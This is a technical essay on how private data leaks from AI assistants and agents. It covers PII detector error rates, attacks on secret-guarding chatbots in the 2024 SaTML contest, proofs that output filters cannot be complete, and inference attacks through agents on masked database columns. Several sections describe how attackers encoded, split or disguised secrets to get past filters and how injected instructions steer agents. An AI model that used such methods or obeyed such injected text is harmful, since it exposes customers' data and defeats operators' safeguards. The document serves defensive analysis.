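A single text can plausibly contain a hundred sensitive values. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports an average of 86 private names, dates, places and organisations per document from the European Court of Human Rights. The paper's own best detectors had a recall of 94 to 96% on German emails and legal texts. At 95% recall, a document with 86 values would leak about four of them, and only about one such document in eighty would leak none. Most replies from the bank's assistant contain far fewer values, but the same calculation applies to a hundred replies with one value each.

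*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested redaction tools for use under a California law that has prosecutors first review cases without seeing names or other signs of race. In 1,067 real police reports, Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of them and OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%. Privacy Filter looks for the names of private people, so some of the names it missed may be those of officials. GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, missed at least one name in 22.8% of reports when it ran on GPT-5.4.

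The team's own redactor, bc2, which gives GPT-4.1 detailed instructions, left a name in 2.1% of reports, down from 11.1% for its first version. The team improved the instructions after studying errors in the same reports, so the final figure may somewhat overstate its accuracy. Even so, a language model with well-tested instructions seems to be much better at removing names than the standard free tools.

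### Misses are not independent

Detectors tend to miss the same kind of value every time, whereas the formula assumes that misses are independent. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four redactors on 100 synthetic résumés, each containing nine personal values. The simplest, which used patterns and was given the applicant's name in advance, found 88.9% of the values. If its misses had been independent, it would have fully redacted about 35 of the résumés (0.889⁹ ≈ 0.35). It fully redacted none, because it missed the referee's name in every résumé. If the same 100 misses had been concentrated in twelve résumés, the other 88 would have been fully redacted.

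The three redactors that added a name recogniser found all 900 values. However, the test was easy because the whole set contained only five different referees' names.

Clustering can therefore help or hurt an operator when nobody is attacking, but it hurts when an attacker can influence the wording. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report that the detector found 98% of the personal data in a standard benchmark. They also tested it on short synthetic examples that differed in whether and where they included a description of the value. Recall was 86% when the description came just before the value, 71% when it came after, and 58% without one. For phone numbers, it fell from 92% to 32%.

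Suppose a reply contains three phone numbers. With a description before each, the chance of catching all three is 0.919³, or about 78%. With no descriptions, it is 0.318³, or about 3%, even though the numbers are undisguised and only the words around them have changed. If a crafted prompt gets the model to write the whole reply in a style that suits the detector badly, all the values in it become likely to escape together. What matters then is recall on the worst wording the model can be made to produce, which is lower than any benchmark average. Deliberately disguising a secret, which the contest in the next section tested, makes detection harder still.

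Automatic redaction can also miss values written only in part, such as initials or the last digits of a number. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the values written in full but only 2% of those written in part. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a detector, found 84% of the partial values. On the most sensitive data, such as health details, religion and dates of birth, Presidio found 7% and Claude 77%. Presidio has no built-in type for much of this data, which partly explains its low scores.

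### What false alarms do to ordinary replies

An operator could respond by making the detector flag more freely, but it would then mask more harmless text in replies to honest users, and these errors compound in the same way. If an ordinary reply contains 20 harmless names, dates and numbers, and the detector wrongly masks 2% of such items, the chance that the reply survives intact is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one reply in three would lose something the customer needed.

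Real detectors are often less precise than that example. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio had 74.7% recall but only 25.4% precision in a setting full of harmless numbers. At those rates, for every 100 genuine items, it masks about 75 of them and about 219 harmless stretches of text, which would make a worked example very hard for a pupil to follow.

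Dates cause similar trouble. In *SurrogateShield*'s comparison of detectors, Presidio's precision on dates of birth was 50.8%, because it flags every date. A bank that masked dates to protect birthdays would also hide payment due dates. Credentials are difficult because, as *PolicyGuard* noted, real keys and examples look alike. Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the credentials in a collection of program code, but a quarter of the text it flagged was harmless. Yashwant and colleagues had to write a list of exceptions after their recogniser mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and they expect every project to need its own.

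Some false alarms reflect disagreement about what counts as private. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that Privacy Filter's precision on legal and medical text is 25 to 27%. De Bourcy and colleagues measured 41% precision on a set of legal and medical questions, but they note that this dataset treats only the questioner's own details as private, so correctly detecting a doctor's name counts as a false alarm. After training on a tenth of the dataset's examples, Privacy Filter reached 96% on both precision and recall. For an operator with a few hundred labelled replies, such training may help more than a better off-the-shelf detector.

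Cisco's *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* instead limits the rate of false alarms to 0.1% and measures recall at that limit. Nvidia's detector found 99.7% of the card numbers in one benchmark, which included data Nvidia had trained it on, and 68.5% in another. Cisco's own detector found at least 97% in both.

Cisco kept false alarms down partly by making the detector rely on context. Its labelling rules treat the digits 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a card number if the text calls them one, but not if the text calls them an order number. This lets customers ask about an order without having its number masked. But the model writes the context in its own replies, and a crafted prompt can make it call a card number an order number. A checksum pattern would flag the digits under either description, but would also mask some genuine order numbers.

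## The 2024 SaTML contest: output filters that knew the secret

The detectors in the two benchmarks had to recognise sensitive values they had not been given. Defenders had an easier task in an early 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on trustworthy machine learning. They had to stop a chatbot from revealing one short secret, and their filters could compare each reply with the exact secret. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, report that attackers got past every defence at least once.

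### How the contest worked

The secret was a random string of six letters and digits. The organisers put it in the system prompt of a chatbot running on either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama-2 70B. A defence could have three parts: extra instructions in the system prompt, a Python function that could change or replace each reply, and a filter in which a model edited the reply. Each part was limited to 512 characters. Because the Python function received both the secret and the reply, one line of code was enough to catch every verbatim copy.

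No attack could have beaten a defence that refused every request, so the organisers tested each defence by hand and on questions from two standard benchmarks, and disqualified those that made the chatbot much less useful. Of the 72 defences that 39 teams submitted, 44 passed.

The attack had two phases. During reconnaissance, teams could chat as often as they liked with every defence, each of which held practice secrets. In the scored phase, each defence had a fixed secret. A team had ten guesses at it, and every chat the team opened took 50 points off a possible 1,050. This is fairly similar to an attack on a commercial product, where an attacker can usually open an account and practise before the real attempt.

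### How often the best defences broke

The contest had 163 registered teams, of which 65 attacked. They held 137,063 chats, and 5,461 of these (4%) produced the correct secret. According to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), the organisers' results post, most defences were broken by many teams. The winning attack team, WreckTheLine, broke more than 30 defences on the first day and all 42 other than its own within a week.

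According to the results post, the two defences by the winning team, Hestia, were broken three times in total. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024), written by contest entrants, lists scores that can be used to work out more of these counts. Each team that broke a defence cut the defence's value by 15%, so a final value of 0.44 means that five teams broke it (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

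| Defending team | Teams that broke its Llama-2 defence | Teams that broke its GPT-3.5 defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hestia (first) | 1 | 2 |
| RSLLM (second) | 5 | 9 |
| WreckTheLine (third) | 6 | 8 |
| Khomsky and colleagues (ninth) | 8 | 10 |

WreckTheLine broke every other team's defences, so it must have been the one team that broke Hestia's Llama-2 defence. A good filter kept out nearly all the attackers, but not the best one.

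### What the winning filters looked for

Hestia's function slid a window along the reply and compared each stretch with the secret, ignoring case and special characters and allowing for one missing character. If it found a match, it returned an empty reply and ended the session. It put all other replies into capitals, and a model then restored normal capitalisation. Because the secret was case-sensitive, this removed part of the information even when the comparison missed a leak.

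RSLLM also randomised the capitalisation of GPT-3.5's replies and had a model repair it, and it put Llama-2's replies entirely into lower case. Its function also removed the secret when the model spelled it out letter by letter. WreckTheLine's function caught the secret in base64, base32 and hexadecimal, which are standard ways of writing data with a limited set of characters.

Removing the case gives little protection. There are 62 letters and digits, counting capitals separately, so six characters allow about 57 billion combinations. A typical secret contains five letters, so an attacker who has all six characters without their case has 2⁵, or 32, candidates. The ten guesses cover nearly a third of them.

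The winning teams relied little on model-based filters. Hestia used its filter only for capitalisation, because the model made unwanted edits when given more complicated instructions. RSLLM's filter could also refuse suspicious replies, but the team did not rely on it because an adaptive attacker (one who studies the defence and adjusts the attack to it) could get past it. WreckTheLine did not use a model-based filter.

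### What decoys added

All three teams also put false secrets in the system prompt. Hestia expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt, so it labelled one of its decoys as the first. WreckTheLine used five decoys, so an attacker who extracted one of the six strings and couldn't tell them apart had a five in six chance of holding a false one.

Decoys give less protection against repeated attempts. They were a fixed part of the prompt, so the same false strings kept appearing, and attackers who noticed this told the model to ignore them. Attackers could also try all six of WreckTheLine's strings within the ten guesses allowed. Debenedetti and colleagues still considered decoys more promising than filtering everything, particularly if a defender can vary them.

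Decoys may work better as an alarm than as a disguise. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, plant false credentials in the model's context and watch for them in its output. If the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* false ones, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the share of leaked decoys that the detector misses. With one real credential, five decoys and a detector that misses a tenth of them, the chance is 5/6 × 0.9, or 75%.

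That figure depends on the attacker choosing blindly. Chauhan and Revankar warn that it can collapse if something in the context shows which credential a working tool uses. The formula's β is another weak point, because an attacker who has the model disguise whatever it reveals will disguise the decoys too. Still, a decoy places little burden on the operator. The bank could add a fictitious customer to its database and treat any appearance of that customer's card number as a sign of an attack, since no honest request would need it.

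### How the secret got past the filters

The attackers needed a way of writing the secret that they and the model both understood and that the filter did not reverse. Each filter depended on some condition about how the secret would appear, and the attackers looked for one they could break:

| The filter worked only if | What the attackers arranged |
|---|---|
| the secret's characters stood side by side | The model put other text between them |
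| capital and small letters alone showed the case | The model described the case in words |
| the reply contained the characters themselves | The model wrote numbers or words that stood for them |
| the whole secret came out together | The model gave one or two characters at a time |

In one practice chat against Hestia's GPT-3.5 defence, the model wrote the secret as the numeric codes of its six characters. Hestia's function searched the reply for strings that resembled the secret, found none, and left the reply unchanged.

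Khomsky and colleagues used a simpler filter, which blocked any reply containing the secret forwards or backwards and any user message containing the word "secret" in any of about twenty languages. Attackers could get past it by calling the secret something else and having the model write it as separate characters. The team used both methods against other defences.

Their experience also suggests why AWS advises blocking credentials instead of masking them. A model that encodes a secret often explains its work, so the plain version appears next to the encoded one. Masking only the plain version leaves the encoded one for the attacker to decode, while blocking the whole reply removes both. Attackers responded by telling the model to give only the encoded result, which left the filter with nothing to match.

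Longer conversations helped the attackers too. Fifteen per cent of the successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the failed ones. Some teams began with harmless questions and tried to extract the secret later. WreckTheLine suggested afterwards that a filter should look for the secret's characters spread across a reply, or across several replies. This would catch more leaks, but almost any long text contains six given characters in order, with other characters between them, so such a filter would probably raise many false alarms.

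Some filters even helped the attackers. Where a filter replaced particular characters, attackers asked innocent questions and watched which characters changed. Other filters responded differently only when the real secret was present, so an attacker could confirm a candidate without using up a guess. (The masked database columns in the next section have a similar weakness.)

### Why no list of forbidden forms is complete

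A defender could respond to each of these attacks by adding another form to the filter's list, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already explained why the list would never be complete. The paper argues that if a text is forbidden, any version that the recipient can turn back into the original, such as an enciphered one, should be forbidden too.

An attacker can get around an output filter with a code that pairs forbidden texts with allowed ones. The attacker instructs the model to send the allowed text in place of its forbidden partner, and nothing in that text shows that it stands for something else. Since any allowed text could be used this way, the filter would have to block everything to be certain of stopping every forbidden message.

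The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding the attacker chooses. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes, although a model that can run programs makes fewer. The attacker also has to choose the encoding without knowing the secret, which rules out some encodings but not ordinary ciphers.

An exact-match filter's list must therefore cover every reversible rewriting the model can perform. Rewritings can also be chained, so a model that can do ten of them can produce up to 100 two-step forms and 1,000 three-step forms. The attacker can also invent new ones, for example by choosing a word to stand for each digit of Joan Price's card number. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that a key encoded in the spacing of a text would pass both model guardrails and data loss prevention, because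 both check only for forbidden content.

A much stricter design permits only replies from an approved set. The bank could do this for opening hours and branch addresses, but hardly for a conversation about a disputed payment. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the restriction makes a model less useful. Even then, an attacker may be able to assemble something forbidden from pieces that are each allowed.

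If the argument is right, more capable models should be harder to filter, and the contest offers some support for this. Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2, even though GPT-3.5 followed the defenders' instructions better, which Hestia at first considered a major advantage. Once an attacker got GPT-3.5 to comply, the model could follow complicated instructions for encoding the secret. It was easier to get Llama-2 to comply, but it usually changed the secret only slightly, and filters caught the altered version.

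Khomsky and colleagues found the same difference when attacking. Their most promising attack on GPT-3.5 hardly worked on Llama-2, which could not do the encoding. Judging by the numbers of successful teams in the table above, all four defending teams also did worse with GPT-3.5, but the differences are small and at least one team used different filters for the two models.

### What the failed chats are worth

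The attackers failed in 96% of their chats, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never obtained a secret. Without a defence, a simple request might have been enough. The filters forced attackers to find out how each defence worked and then design an attack for it, which will put off anyone who is merely curious.

The 4% success rate is for a single chat, but the average pairing of an attacking team with a defence involved about 116 chats. The team obtained the secret at least once in 610 of the 1,186 pairings in the contest data, or 51%.

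The rules favoured persistent attackers. Defenders could not update a filter once the attack had begun or exclude a team that was obviously probing it. A bank can do both, and its filters can exceed the contest's limit of 512 characters of code. Other conditions helped the defenders. They had to protect only one short string, which no honest user needed to see, so a filter could block it freely. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder when the protected material is larger and less definite, such as other clients' data.

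### Limits on attempts, and several filters at once

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are now very old, so the contest is mainly useful as history. Later experiments have tested some of the measures its rules excluded.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied a public game run by their employer, the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. In late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts to versions that ran on three OpenAI models. The defences included a check for certain strings, a second model that judged the exchange, a strong system prompt, and a combination of all three. Only players who had beaten each defence separately could try the combination, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of those who tried it succeeded, depending on the chatbot's task. Some players presumably lost interest, so a determined attacker would do better.

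The team also simulated a rule that ends a session after three flagged messages. It stopped 75% of the attacks that had escaped all the separate defences. The rule cuts off some honest users whose questions resemble attacks, and it does little if the attacker can open a new session, so an operator would do better to count attempts by account.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) helps to explain why the combination is hard to beat. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and refine attack programs against a copy of the game that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The best programs succeeded in 70% of attempts against an exact-match output filter and in 80% against a model that judged the output. None succeeded against a defence that combined both with two checks on incoming messages. Attacks had to request the password in coded form to get past the output filter, but the incoming checks caught such requests.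 Innocent-sounding requests passed the incoming checks but drew out the password in plain text, which the output filter caught.

In the same study, programs that wrote new defences fixed all the vulnerabilities within ten rounds, but these defences were tested against a fixed set of 18 attackers, who could not respond to them.

That is a serious limitation, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed by attacking twelve published defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the twelve were detectors for malicious prompts. Three let through over 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth 71%, although it helped the attacking program that it could see each detector's confidence score.

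These detectors looked for malicious instructions and did not compare replies with a known secret. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well exact matching works, but they cast doubt on the incoming checks that made the combined defence in the password game so strong. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### Newer models and disguised secrets

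Newer models do not reliably protect a secret by themselves. Deep and colleagues ran their automated attacker against three undefended models. It extracted all three secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 300 rounds. However, their scoring did not count disguised secrets.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested disguises by giving an agent a dummy secret and having it read web pages that an attacker controlled. One of their defences tried to undo known encodings in the outgoing text before comparing it with the secret. It failed every time against ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, because they had not built it to decode that cipher. A developer could add ROT13 in minutes, but the attacker could then switch to another disguise. The model could reliably produce five of the six encodings they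 tried.

The same experiments show that an outsider may need only a few attempts. None of the openly malicious pages worked on GPT-4o. When Rahman and Kim presented the leak as a routine technical step, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording. With three wordings of one such method, the chance that at least one worked was about 96%. An attacker could send each wording in a separate email, so a limit on attempts per session would not help much.

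An allowlist, which lets traffic go only to listed destinations, stopped every attack in their tests because it does not depend on how the model writes the secret. But the operator has to know all the legitimate destinations in advance, and an allowlist does not protect against a stranger in the bank's chat window, who receives the reply directly.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's leading models can follow much more complicated instructions. There seems to be no published test in which one of these models sits behind an exact-match filter, the attacker can adapt, and encoded secrets count as leaks. The evidence so far suggests that such a filter will stop accidental and careless leaks but fail against an attacker who can practise.

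Another approach is to detect attacks before the model writes anything. Chauhan and Revankar trained a detector on the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and compared it with filters that read the finished text. They scored each by the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless request, so guessing would score 0.5. Searching the text for the secret scored 0.73, and their detector scored 0.998. The detector also handled encodings that were not in its training data. They describe the results as preliminary because they come from small open models under controlled conditions. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model from a cloud provider does not normally have.

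## SQL Server's masked columns: working out hidden values from permitted answers

In an inference attack, the attacker works out a hidden value from a series of answers, none of which contains it. Attackers in the SaTML contest, by contrast, needed the chatbot to write the secret in some form, however disguised. The problem of inference is much older than chatbots, and a masking feature in Microsoft's SQL Server, a widely used database, shows how it works.

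### How a masked column works

Applications query SQL Server in SQL, a language for specifying which rows and columns the database should return. Since 2016, SQL Server has included dynamic data masking, which lets a designer mark a column as sensitive and choose a mask for it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the stored data stays the same. SQL Server masks the results of each query as it returns them, unless the user has a permission called UNMASK. Administrators always get the real values.

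The documentation gives this row from a membership table as an example:

| Column | Mask | Stored value | What an ordinary user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Partial, keeping the first and last letters | Roberto | Rxxxxxo |
| Last name | None | Tamburello | Tamburello |
| Phone | Default | 555.123.4567 | xxxx |
| Email | Email | RTamburello@contoso.com | RXXX@XXXX.com |
| Discount code | Random, from 1 to 100 | 10 | 91, with a new draw for each query |

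The default mask replaces numbers with zero and dates with 1 January 1900. A fifth mask, added in SQL Server 2022, hides chosen parts of a date, such as the year.

This masked row may already reveal more than the designer intended. The surname is visible, so anyone who knows that the company forms its email addresses from an initial and a surname can work out the hidden address.

SQL Server also masks anything a query computes from a masked column. A user who asks for each salary plus one dollar, or for the average salary, gets zero. This blocks an obvious way to work out salaries, but an AI agent that runs such a query might tell an honest manager that the average salary is $0. The random mask could mislead an agent more easily, because a discount code of 91 looks real.

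The weakness is that SQL Server masks only the values a query returns and uses the true values to evaluate the query's conditions. To list the employees who earn more than $50,000, for example, it compares each true salary with 50,000. Redgate, a company that sells database tools, points out that masking would be much less useful otherwise, since nobody could sort customers into bands by credit limit or look one up by a masked name.

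### Microsoft's advice for AI agents

Microsoft's blog post *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (February 2026) calls masking "especially valuable" for a database that an AI agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Its example hides most of each customer's email address and phone number, and all but the last four digits of each Social Security number. In a list headed "Why This Is Safe", the post says that the database enforces the masking and that applications cannot bypass it. Its only warning is that masking is not encryption, so privileged users can still read the data.

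Microsoft has been more cautious elsewhere. Ten years earlier, *use dynamic data masking to obfuscate your sensitive data* (Microsoft, 2016) warned that the feature does not fully protect against malicious administrators who run exhaustive queries. The documentation recommends masking for applications with predefined queries, and says that it prevents accidental exposure but "doesn't protect against malicious intent to infer the underlying data". In April 2026, two months after the advice on agents, *Dynamic Data Masking* (MadhumitaTripathyMSFT, 2026) listed inference first among the things the feature does not protect against, and described it as expected behaviour.

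The February advice is sound if the bank's assistant can only fetch a customer's record by account number, because it never receives the hidden card digits and so cannot reveal them. But an agent that writes its own queries is the kind of user the documentation warns about, and anyone who can steer the agent gains the same access. The February post does not distinguish between the two, so a developer who relied on it could easily give a query-writing agent a database with masked columns and think the data was safe.

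### Twenty questions for a salary

Microsoft's documentation illustrates the problem using a masked salary column. A user who sees every salary as 0 queries for employees who earn more than $99,999 and less than $100,001. The database returns Jane Doe and John Smith, each with a salary of 0. If salaries are in whole dollars, both earn exactly $100,000. The mask worked as designed, but the user could still work out the salaries because the query returned those two rows.

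An attacker can narrow down a hidden amount with a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a salary is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,048,575, which makes 1,048,576 possibilities. Asking whether it is at least $524,288 rules out half of them, whatever the answer. The next question halves the remainder. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, twenty questions leave one possibility. In general, an attacker needs log₂ *N* yes-or-no questions, rounded up to a whole number, to single out one of *N* equally likely values.

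| Hidden value | Possibilities | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole-dollar salary below $1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A Social Security number, all nine digits masked | 1,000,000,000 | 30 |
| A Social Security number with the last four digits showing | 100,000 | 17 |
| A 16-digit card number with the last four digits showing | 1,000,000,000,000 | 40 |
| The same card number, if the attacker knows the issuer's six digits and uses the checksum | 100,000 | 17 |

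The four visible digits in Microsoft's February example therefore save an attacker 13 questions. Hiding more digits does not help much, because the attacker needs only three or four more questions for each one.

These counts assume that the attacker learns only yes or no, about one person at a time, but a database query can usually return much more. Redgate logged in to a sample database with an account that could only read tables, and compared the masked transaction amounts with an ordinary table of ranges. A single query returned the range for every transaction. The ranges were 1,000 wide, but Redgate noted that they could be as narrow as 1. A similar comparison revealed the first two characters of customers' masked names and addresses. The account could also list the masked columns, which helped show where the sensitive data was.

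An attacker who can only test true-or-false conditions can still test them on every employee at once. A salary below 1,048,576 can be written with twenty binary digits. The attacker asks which employees have a 1 in the first position, then in the second, and so on. The twenty resulting lists of names reveal every such salary, however many employees the company has.

### When an agent asks the questions

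Suppose a bank masks customers' balances and gives its staff an agent that turns ordinary questions into SQL. An employee without the UNMASK permission asks which customers at the local branch have more than $1,000 in their accounts. The agent writes the query, and the database returns Joan Price's name with her balance masked as zero. Because she is on the list, the employee knows she has more than $1,000. With at most nineteen more questions of this kind, the employee can work out that she has $1,204.

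The agent also removes most of the effort. The employee doesn't need to know SQL and can describe the goal once, leaving the agent to plan the search. An outsider can do the same by hiding instructions in a letter of complaint. Those instructions have to work only once, and the agent can then run twenty queries within one task.

When the agent does the whole search, it may write the finished value in its reply, where an output mask could still catch it. A detector could recognise a Social Security number, but a balance or a salary would probably pass, since Bedrock's filter, for example, has no type for either. The attacker can also ask for the twenty separate answers instead and work out the value from them.

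The same kind of attack can work against a language model. If the application puts Joan Price's full record in the model's context and masks only the reply, a stranger can ask whether a certain digit of her card number is greater than four. The reply is "yes" or "no", and no detector of sensitive values would flag either word. Models sometimes make mistakes when they compare numbers, and one wrong answer misdirects the search. An attacker can allow for this by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer, which raises the number of questions needed for the card number from 40 to 120.

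The permitted answer may be an application's decision rather than a reply. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of AI that makes decisions inside applications, describes an authorised user who words a request so that the decision depends on a hidden attribute, such as whether a record shows heart disease. The user never sees the record, only which option the application chose. The paper also covers users who can see the probability of each option, which gives them more information than the choice alone.

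### How often agents give the answers

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would reveal forbidden information by combining permitted queries. In its example, the attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total in all regions except North, which has only one taxpayer. Both totals are ordinary statistics, but subtracting the second from the first gives that taxpayer's bill.

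The team tried two versions of the attack, with 25 attempts at each on every system. The attacker either asked the questions one by one or gave the agent a single goal and let it plan the queries. The team also ran one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with four models.

| System | Attacker asks each question | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
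| Google's BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

One success in 25 attempts is a rate of 4%, so the small differences mean little. The team also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, so the rates do not measure how often an agent revealed an exact value. Still, three of the four models resisted the single goal much better than the step-by-step questions, probably because the goal reveals the attacker's purpose, while each separate question looks like normal work. Today's leading models are newer than all four and may do better.

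Yes-or-no questions were also effective at extracting private details in a test without a database. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a private document, a task and a policy on what to withhold, then had a second model try to extract the protected details. Of five attack strategies, including open requests and prompt injection, narrowing a detail down with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions produced the lowest average privacy score and the widest differences between models. Across all the strategies, the leading models withheld more than 99% of the protected details, while the weakest small model gave away over half.

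The 99% figure may be somewhat too high, because the scoring software searched the conversation for the text of each protected detail. It could miss details that a model's answers implied without stating, which are the kind of leak an inference attack is designed to produce.

In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise a dangerous series of questions. They built 540 conversations with databases, some harmless and some containing one of nine kinds of inference attack. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the attacks that close in on a target step by step and 92% of those that ask for everybody outside the protected group, but only half of those that use totals and averages. It also wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless conversations.

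A simple rule-based check for sensitive queries did far worse, catching 24%, 36% and 3% of the same three kinds of attack. A small, specially trained Llama model caught 96%, 96% and 80%, but it also flagged nearly 16% of the harmless conversations. Liu and colleagues generated the training data and the benchmark with the same process, which probably favours their model.

None of the three studies used SQL Server's masked columns, and no one seems to have published a test of an agent against them. Such a test would mostly measure how readily the agent runs the queries needed to infer hidden values, because the database answers those queries reliably.

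### Two kinds of adversary

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), a sequel to the paper on encodings discussed in the previous section, distinguishes between security adversaries and inferential adversaries. A security adversary tries to force a particular forbidden output, such as Joan Price's card number, and either gets it or fails. An inferential adversary wants information, which it can work out from outputs that are all permissible. Most output masks, and most tests of them, are designed only for security adversaries.

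To measure what an inferential adversary gains, Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage. Let *q* be the forbidden question, *a*\* its correct answer, and *h* what the adversary has gathered from the conversation. Then

leakage = p(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) × log [ p(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) / p(*a*\* | *q*) ]

Here p(*a*\* | *q*) is the probability that the adversary gives the correct answer before the conversation, and p(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) is the probability afterwards. The logarithm grows with the ratio of the second to the first. It has the same value for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, so the formula multiplies it by the final probability.

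For the masked salary, with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits, the formula gives:

| Questions answered | Salaries still possible | Probability of the true salary | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | about one in a million | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 15 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.47 |
| 19 | 2 | 50% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 20 |

By this measure, the first ten answers leak almost nothing, and the twentieth leaks more than the other nineteen together. But the twentieth question looks just like the first, so a filter that checks each answer separately has no basis for blocking the last one.

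### The cost of a guarantee

A defence against inferential adversaries has to limit the leakage from a whole conversation. Glukhov and colleagues propose one based on randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The system gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. The operator sets

*t* = ε / *L*, or 1 if that is smaller,

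where ε is the average leakage the operator will accept from one question, and *L* is the expected leakage from the most revealing question anyone could ask.

Suppose the operator accepts a leak of 0.1 bits, and the attacker starts out considering all 1,048,576 possible salaries equally likely. The attacker would learn the most by asking for the salary itself, since a true answer leaks 20 bits. So *t* is 0.1 / 20, or 0.005, and the system answers one question in 200.

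Honest users get blanks at the same rate. If a blank is worthless to them, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the system's expected usefulness falls to a fraction *t* of what it was (half of one per cent in this example). The guarantee also weakens with repetition, because the limit for *k* questions asked in separate conversations is *k* times ε, plus a term that depends on how the answers are related. The operator therefore still has to restrict the number of questions.

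Randomised response is a blunt method, but the paper also proves a limit for every defence that guarantees a bound on leakage. The more an honest user's question overlaps with the forbidden one, the less the defence can let that user learn. For example, a loan officer at the bank may need to know whether Joan Price has more than $1,000. An attacker searching for her balance needs the same fact, and no filter can give it to one and withhold it from the other based on the text alone, so the operator has to know who is asking. For questions that have little to do with her balance, such as the branch's opening hours, the theorem allows a defence to leave the answers just as useful.

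The proofs concern worst-case guarantees. A bank might accept a defence that usually works and burdens its customers much less, but it could not then promise that nobody will work out a balance.

Glukhov and colleagues also ran an experiment on hazardous knowledge rather than private records. They used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small attacking model broke each question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to a larger model behind input and output filters, and combined the answers. They compared this attack with PAIR, an automated method for getting a model to answer a forbidden question directly.

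With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 when the attacker asked harmless-looking questions and 0.43 when it used PAIR. The filters raised 0.34 flags per attack against the harmless-looking questions and 1.15 against PAIR. The other comparisons showed the same pattern, though in one of the four the difference could have been due to chance. These results support the idea that filters are worse at stopping inference than direct requests. We can't infer much from them about how fast a bank's database would leak, because questions about chemistry have no equivalent of halving a range of numbers.

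### Which step each remedy blocks

An inference attack on a masked column has four steps. The attacker chooses a condition, the database tests it against the true value, the result affects an answer the attacker receives, and the attacker repeats this until one value remains. The common remedies interfere with different steps:

| Remedy | Step it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries | Choosing the condition | Searches through any blank that the user can fill in |
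| Row-level permissions | Testing the condition, on other people's rows | Inference about rows the user may read |
| No access to the column | Testing the condition | Values copied into other columns, such as free-text notes |
| Encryption | Testing the condition, for anyone without the key | Matches between equal values, in some schemes |
| Random noise | Learning from a total or an average | Questions about one person, which need exact answers |
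| Query limits | Repeating the question | Queries that return a lot at once, and attackers who share answers |
| Auditing | None, but it can reveal the repetition | Everything the attacker learns before someone reads the log |

Microsoft designed masking for fixed queries, which a developer writes in advance. The agent only chooses a query and fills in details such as an account number. The developer still has to check which details can be filled in. If one query lists customers above a balance that the user sets, an attacker can work out hidden balances by running that query alone with different amounts.

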